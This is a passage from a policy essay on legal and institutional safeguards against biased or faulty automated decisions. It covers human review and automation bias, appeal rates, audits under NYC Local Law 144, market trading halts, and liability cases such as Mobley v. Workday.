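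The rationale is that the first claimant has already had a human review. They may also have other remedies, such as a benefits tribunal or a discrimination claim. But if the recommendation was biased and the official adopted the bias, the claimant lost these safeguards because of a review that did little to protect them. In the EU, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision under the SCHUFA judgment. UK courts may take that judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

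Huq argues that public bodies already have a duty that can partly fill the gap. It comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which a minister had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to help select the pupils, but the minister had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Britain's highest court held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question. Huq therefore argues that an official who relies on AI must find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case, and needs to know more when relying on the system more heavily.

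The duty sets a low minimum, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because once an authority depends on a system, information about that system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

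This is an argument about how courts should apply the duty, but a 2020 ruling under equality law lends it some support. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never trying to establish whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An inquiry of that kind would bring evidence about groups into an individual case. An authority that had never compared its system's error rates between groups might then struggle to defend even one refusal. The claimant would still have to know that AI was involved and be able to afford a court case, and the duty doesn't bind private employers or banks.

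### Australia's planned rules

Australia is still preparing general rules for automated government decisions. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework that would give people plain-language notice and a clear path to review, and give independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began a consultation in late 2024. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work on regulation.

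A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act imposes a narrower duty from 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make using software and personal information. Unlike Article 22C, the duty extends to decisions in which software plays a substantial part but a person has the final say. However, it requires only a general description in a policy that few people read, and it gives nobody a right to a review.

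### Telling reviewers about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not financial trading. Providers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this as apparently the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

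This division of duties fits the causes of automation bias poorly, because the explicit duty to raise awareness falls on the provider, while the organisation using the system controls the reviewers' workload, training and time. A provider might treat a warning in the manual as sufficient. Experiments give little reason to expect warnings to help much, since professionals who had been told that a system might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as a fair one. The legal analysis argues that Article 14 should require measures that reduce the bias, but it also warns of overcorrection, in which reviewers reject sound advice to be safe.

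Some systems may fall outside the duty. A provider can decide for itself that a system used in hiring or lending isn't high-risk, for example because it only checks a completed human assessment and isn't meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Nobody has to approve this judgment before the system goes on sale. Yet because of automation bias, a system that is only supposed to support a human decision can determine it in practice.

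Complying with Article 14 also doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22. A trained reviewer who knows about automation bias may still rely so heavily on a score that, under the SCHUFA judgment, the score counts as the decision.

There is no evidence yet on how well Article 14 works, because the duties for high-risk systems haven't started. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that in June the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the amendments postponed the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

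### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

A requirement for human review offers little protection if the law doesn't specify what the reviewer has to do. Many US states require insurers' doctors to review claims before refusing them on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news outlet ProPublica reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The system checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim were among those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, it sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial.

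According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials. A doctor signed each denial, but nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the denials were in effect unsupervised.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX is a simple matching tool that doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. Its description of the software appears to be right, so the case is evidence about nominal review, not machine learning. The review does happen after treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for that treatment.

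Patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge considered whether the allegations could support a legal claim, and did not decide whether they were true or whether Cigna had broken the law.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes that experts check the time stamps on oversight decisions for signs of inattention. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds is enough to show that the reviews were nominal, even if the reviewers say they were careful. A longer time proves much less, because someone can spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the score. If reviewers know that managers will check only the time, they can also leave the file open without reading it.

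### Errors that nobody appeals

An appeal corrects a wrong refusal only if the person files one and the reviewer reverses the decision. The share of wrong refusals corrected is therefore the share appealed multiplied by the share of those that reviewers reverse. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 95% of wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

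Appeal rates are even lower at other insurers. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appealed fewer than 1% of refused in-network claims in 2023. Insurers reversed about 44% of the appealed refusals. These figures include refusals by staff as well as by software, and many of the unappealed refusals were probably correct. But the high reversal rate suggests that a low appeal rate is poor evidence that errors are rare.

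An appeal body also needs the power and the evidence to reverse a decision. South African grant applicants could appeal but couldn't submit new evidence. The body's independence from the original decision-maker matters too. One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, got Cigna to pay for a $350 blood test only after an outside reviewer overruled the company.

Appeals can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 20% appeal, but in the second only 5% do, perhaps because fewer of them speak the language or can get advice. If 80% of appeals succeed, they correct 160 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, leaving 840 people wrongly refused in the first group and 960 in the second.

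Some biases would survive even if everyone appealed. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 borderline applicants from each of two groups, and either approval or refusal would be reasonable for every applicant. The model refuses 500 from one group and 600 from the other. An appeal body that asks whether each refusal was reasonable will uphold all 1,100. The extra 100 refusals are visible only in the totals, and no individual file shows who would have been approved without the bias. For the same reason, an appeal against one employer can't address the harm of being rejected by every employer that uses similar models.

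A successful appeal can help people who didn't appeal, if the institution uses it to find the faulty rule and then reopens every case the rule decided. If the institution has no duty to do this, it can settle the few cases that people contest and keep the rule, as happened with Robodebt.

Making appeals easier also has a drawback, because staff have more of them to review. If a system refuses 100,000 people and 5% appeal, reviewing each case for half an hour takes 2,500 hours, or the work of one or two people for a year. If chatbots make appeals so easy to write that half of those refused send one, the reviews take 25,000 hours. An agency that didn't plan for this may be tempted to let software handle the appeals as well.

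### The dispute over requiring human oversight

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials should keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found two flaws. First, research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because a person is supposedly checking them, and they allow an agency or vendor to blame a front-line official for failures that the official had little chance of preventing.

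In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend human oversight on three grounds. People may correct a system's errors and biases. They can answer for a decision, whereas software can't be held liable. They can also respond with empathy to circumstances the system doesn't take into account. For example, a teacher who talks to a failing student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability or duties at home, and can then offer more time or another form of assessment. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may lack the time or knowledge to challenge a system, and that the AI Act only partly supports these aims.

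The argument from empathy is the strongest of the three, because it relies on something the reviewer knows and the system doesn't. A benefits official who can talk to a claimant may learn that a bank deposit was a loan, which the deposit record alone would not show. Spotting a slight bias across thousands of files is a different task, and experiments give little reason to think that reviewers do it well. The argument from accountability depends on who is held responsible. Holding the official responsible is fair only if that official had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and in many systems managers control all three.

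Green proposes that an agency show that an algorithm is suitable for the task, and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, before putting the system up for public review and approval. The agency could still rely on an official to hear about a claimant's circumstances, but it couldn't cite that official as its protection against bias without first testing whether officials catch it.

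## Safeguards that limit a deployment as a whole

Some safeguards act on a whole system or market. An agency can test a system before using it, an auditor can compare its results between groups, and an exchange can stop trading. These measures can address problems that appeals miss, because an appeal corrects only one decision, and only if somebody complains. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these measures.

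### Before a system goes live

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to most federal departments since 2020. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete and publish an impact assessment. The assessment consists of about a hundred questions on matters such as whom the decisions affect and how easily the department could reverse them. The answers produce a risk score, which puts the system in one of four levels. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision.

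The risk level depends heavily on the department's own answers. A system that scores 55% of the maximum risk falls in level III, which starts just above 50%. But if the department also scores at least 80% on the questions about precautions, such as testing for bias, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. That moves the system to level II, which allows fully automated decisions. The reduction is reasonable if the precautions work, but it depends only on whether the department has them. There is little evidence on whether these assessments have prevented errors. An assessment can also leave out the main problem, as the Robodebt proposal did when it went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging.

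Public registers are cheaper, and they let outsiders find out which systems exist, but agencies decide what to list. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a City & State New York (2026) article on a review by the state comptroller. The city says its latest annual list has a record number of tools, which could reflect either more use or better reporting. Agencies may also omit fixed rules like income averaging because they don't think of them as algorithms.

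In a staged release, an institution starts with a small share of cases and expands only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. Software companies often update their products this way, but the law rarely requires it. Suppose Michigan had checked the first 200 fraud findings that MiDAS made by itself, and had agreed to stop if more than 10% were wrong. At the 85% error rate that the later review found, about 170 would have been wrong. The state would have stopped after staff reviewed 200 files, avoiding about 40,000 automatic accusations.

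The condition for stopping has to be set in advance, because people who have invested in a project can explain away bad results. Australia piloted Robodebt in 2015, found that only about 40% of people made contact, and went ahead. A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at scale. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 trading agents but in 92% of runs with 200, so a trial with 100 agents would probably have looked safe.

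### Offices whose biases cancel out

Once a system is running, comparing outcomes between groups is the most direct check for bias, but pooled totals can hide it, as they did with pymetrics' models. Suppose an agency has two offices that use different versions of a model:

| Office | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| North | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| South | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
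| Total | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |

The totals are identical, yet in each office the less successful group's approval rate is only 0.71 times the other's, below the four-fifths threshold.

Totals can also suggest bias where there is none. For example, one office might approve 80% of applicants from each group, and another 40%. If most of group A applies to the first office and most of group B to the second, the totals will show a large gap between the groups even though each office treats them alike. Auditing each office separately avoids both mistakes.

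Auditing each office separately means smaller samples. With 30 applicants from each group and approval rates around 60%, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 13 points, so an office could have a serious bias that its audit can't detect. Auditors can combine several years of one office's decisions, but small offices will remain hard to judge.

In the interview with Smith, Rishi Bommasani recommends that vendors measure adverse impact for each of their models separately, and that employers ask for the results before they buy. His co-author Sarah Bana suspects that when buyers are told a product has passed an audit, they take the claim at face value.

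### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers who use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Since July 2023, they have had to get an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides each race and sex group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though the figure might help an applicant who sued for discrimination under another law.

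Few employers have published audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The other 98% may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions (Consumer Reports, *New Research*). Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. *Null Compliance* (2024) concludes that outsiders therefore can't tell an employer who is breaking the law from one whom it doesn't cover.

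Most of the published audits show no ratio below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues give reasons to doubt these results. They show that violations of the four-fifths rule could go undetected because many applicants don't state their race or sex. For tools that give scores, the audit compares how many people in each group score above the median, which isn't how most employers use scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, for a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.66.

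The law also leaves out age and disability. Bone and colleagues found more consistent bias in language models on age than on any other characteristic, so an employer could pass a Local Law 144 audit with a model that regularly marks down older applicants.

New York State's comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its helpline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, in some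 cases, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using automated tools because of the law, even though the city had not brought any enforcement actions. Whether this helped applicants depends on the bias of the recruiters who took over. None of these reviews measured whether the law reduced bias in hiring.

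### Finding errors among the rejected

Selection rates show whom a model rejects, but not which of those people would have done well. To learn that, an employer has to let some of them through. Suppose a model rejects 40,000 of 100,000 applicants, and the employer interviews a random 400 of those it rejected. If 40 prove suitable, the model has probably rejected about 4,000 suitable people, give or take 1,200. If the 400 are split evenly between two groups, and 30 are suitable in one but only 10 in the other, the model is probably too strict with the first.

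At $100 an interview, this check would cost $40,000. A lender's costs would be higher, because some of the people it lent to would default. The interviewers shouldn't know who came from the random sample, or they may judge those people more harshly. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions runs a similar check on requests for benefit advances. Bana advises employers to repeat the check regularly, because jobs tend to change faster than the models that screen applicants for them. An employer that rejects 40 people a year can't learn much from such a small random sample, but a vendor could combine the samples of many small clients.

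An institution with access to its model can also rerun single decisions with altered inputs. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that changes an applicant's sex, race, age and close proxies for them to the values of the favoured group, then checks whether the decision changes. Barach tested it on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for passing the screening. Reviewers checking the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed because of those characteristics, compared with 6% if they had chosen cases by group.

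The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Barach defined harm as the same change in outcome that the method tests for. An auditor also has to decide in advance which inputs are proxies and which are qualifications. In pymetrics' games, caution could be both. Still, such a tool could help an institution find the people a biased model has harmed, which appeals and selection rates can't do.

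### Variety and its cost in accuracy

If institutions use different models, a person whom one model misjudges has a better chance elsewhere. But the alternatives may be less accurate. Suppose 10,000 honest people each apply for an account at two banks that screen for fraud, and the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.4. Using the formula for two models making the same error gives:

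| Models | Error rate of each | Wrong refusals in total | People refused by both banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 2% | 400 | 200 |
| Two different models | 2% | 400 | 82 |
| Two different models | 3% | 600 | 125 |
| Two different models | 5% | 1,000 | 215 |

When the models are equally accurate, having banks use different ones more than halves the number of people refused by every bank, without reducing accuracy. If the alternative models have a 3% error rate, variety still means fewer people are refused everywhere, but the banks make 200 more wrong refusals. At 5%, variety increases both the number of people refused everywhere and the number of wrong refusals. A regulator who wanted variety would therefore have to make sure that the alternatives were nearly as accurate as the best model.

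Buyers have little reason of their own to choose different models from one another. A bank that chooses a less accurate model bears the cost, while the benefit goes to people other banks have refused. Limiting any one supplier's market share could help, but regulators would first need to know who uses which model.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues propose that suppliers of general-purpose models disclose whom they supply. They would leave most fairness testing to the organisations that use the models, because a supplier can't foresee every use. They acknowledge that disclosure doesn't guarantee better conduct, although publicity has led some companies to change their systems.

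Outside researchers also need access to results. Bana says she knows of no other independent team that has had the kind of access to a hiring vendor's data that pymetrics gave hers. Vendors have reasons to refuse, including applicants' privacy, trade secrets and, for some, the expectation of bad results. Voluntary access may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

Incident reporting would alert institutions to failures at others with the same supplier. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is mainly about the most advanced models. It lists ten gaps in UK rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to halt a deployment. Reporting works better for sudden failures, such as an agent making thousands of wrong payments, than for a 2-point gap in approval rates, which an institution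 may not notice and so would not report.

### Stopping a market

When falling prices trigger more selling, a trading halt gives buyers time to arrive. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. Individual shares have their own shorter pauses.

The evidence on halts is mixed. During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough for selling to ease and prices to start recovering. In March 2020 US exchanges halted all share trading on four days, but prices kept falling for weeks because the pandemic had made companies less valuable. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week. After a first halt at a 5% fall, investors rushed to sell before a 7% fall closed the market for the day, so the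 rule probably made the fall worse.

This suggests that halts work best when a fall comes from a temporary shortage of buyers, and that they can backfire when traders expect them. If AI agents were selling because of a false report about a company, a pause would give the company time to deny it. But agents that didn't check for new information would still try to sell when trading resumed.

A shutdown switch stops one firm's trading and leaves the rest of the market open. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In 2012, faulty trading software, conventional rather than AI, lost the US broker Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. A switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. Switches can also do harm if many firms press them together, because the firms' buy orders disappear along with their sell orders.

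In *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) suggested exploring similar measures for AI, which would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also said that having a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic. Reuters took the speech as a signal that finance needs rules specific to AI (Seers, 2026), but Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed". To switch off one faulty model, authorities would need to know which accounts use it, and existing trading records don't show this.

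### When many firms share a supplier

Under a separate UK regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier, such as a cloud or AI provider, as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt the financial system. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then oversee the services it provides to financial firms, under rules they published in November 2024. Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that no supplier had been designated by 1 April 2026, but that officials were gathering evidence for decisions. The committee's chair complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026). The minister responsible expected the first decisions during 2026. The EU designated 19 suppliers under a similar regime in November 2025.

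The UK regime addresses disruption at a shared supplier more than firms' dependence on it. It can make the supplier more reliable without reducing the number of firms that rely on it. It also offers little protection against a model that works without interruption but leads every firm to sell at once or refuse the same customers.

Backup systems deal with outages more directly. In her Sintra speech, Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate systems to fall back on, or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, like those Ukraine's banks set up in 2022. Such backups are expensive and sit idle most of the time. They protect a bank from its supplier's outage only if they don't depend on the same supplier.

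### Who pays when a tool discriminates

Employers, banks and agencies can test a tool on their own cases, but only the developer can change the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in September 2026 that UK law lets powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for everyone in the supply chain to have due diligence duties that depend on their role and the severity of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and a single regulator could punish violations.

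The proposals are not law. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In 2024 the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but its latest legislative programme contains no AI bill, as the campaign group Glitch notes in *AI*.

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Applicants sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its tools look only at qualifications and that employers make the decisions. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the latest claims proceed, without deciding whether they are true. One claim is that the software screens out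 people with disabilities based on signs such as gaps in employment. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim over age, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject wider classes that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 and that each employer sets up the tools differently. Workday also says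 applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Workday's last point is weak evidence that the tools had no effect, because most applications fail whatever software an employer uses. Comparing rejection rates by age would show much more, but Workday says the data both sides have exchanged don't include age, so the applicants' expert could not analyse it. The differences between employers are a good reason to audit each position separately, but they also make it harder for the applicants to show that thousands of people suffered the same wrong.

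Colorado has written a division of liability into law. Its 2024 AI act would have required regular impact assessments, but LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new act relies more on rights attached to individual decisions. People who get a bad result are entitled to an explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and meaningful human review. Developers must tell their customers about a system's intended uses, known limits and types of training data.

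葉 (2026) explains in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that under Colorado's new AI act, if a decision breaks the state's discrimination law, the developer and the organisation using the system share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the customer used the system as intended. This gives developers a reason to test for intended uses, but also to describe those uses narrowly. Individuals can't sue under the act itself. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give violators 60 days to fix the problem.

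The act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because the AI company xAI had sued over the earlier act. But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated 1 January as companies' deadline to comply.

### Cost, small firms and overlapping rules

Business groups object that Colorado is moving too fast. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state hasn't estimated what compliance will cost. The state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that the promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The complaint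 about timing is fair, since the state was still revising the detailed rules in October. The missing cost estimate is a weaker argument against the duties themselves, because it doesn't show that the costs exceed the benefits.

Fixed costs burden small firms most. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer with a million applicants pays 2 cents for each, while one with 200 applicants pays $100. Exempting small firms would leave a gap in oversight if thousands of them use the same tool. Requiring the vendor to pay for the audit would spread the cost, but the vendor would need to report results for each model, not just a total for all its customers. Lighter rules for harmless uses also reduce the burden. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026), the Joint Committee would apply such rules to systems for shopping and simple administration.

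Companies also complain of duplicated and conflicting rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology firms, banks and others told Colorado its draft could clash with existing laws. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds for who must comply as "vastly different". A company that operates in both may have to assess one system twice. Regulators could reduce the cost by accepting the same audit for several purposes, but only if that audit is thorough enough for the strictest of them. An audit under Local Law 144, for instance, would not cover the age discrimination alleged against Workday.
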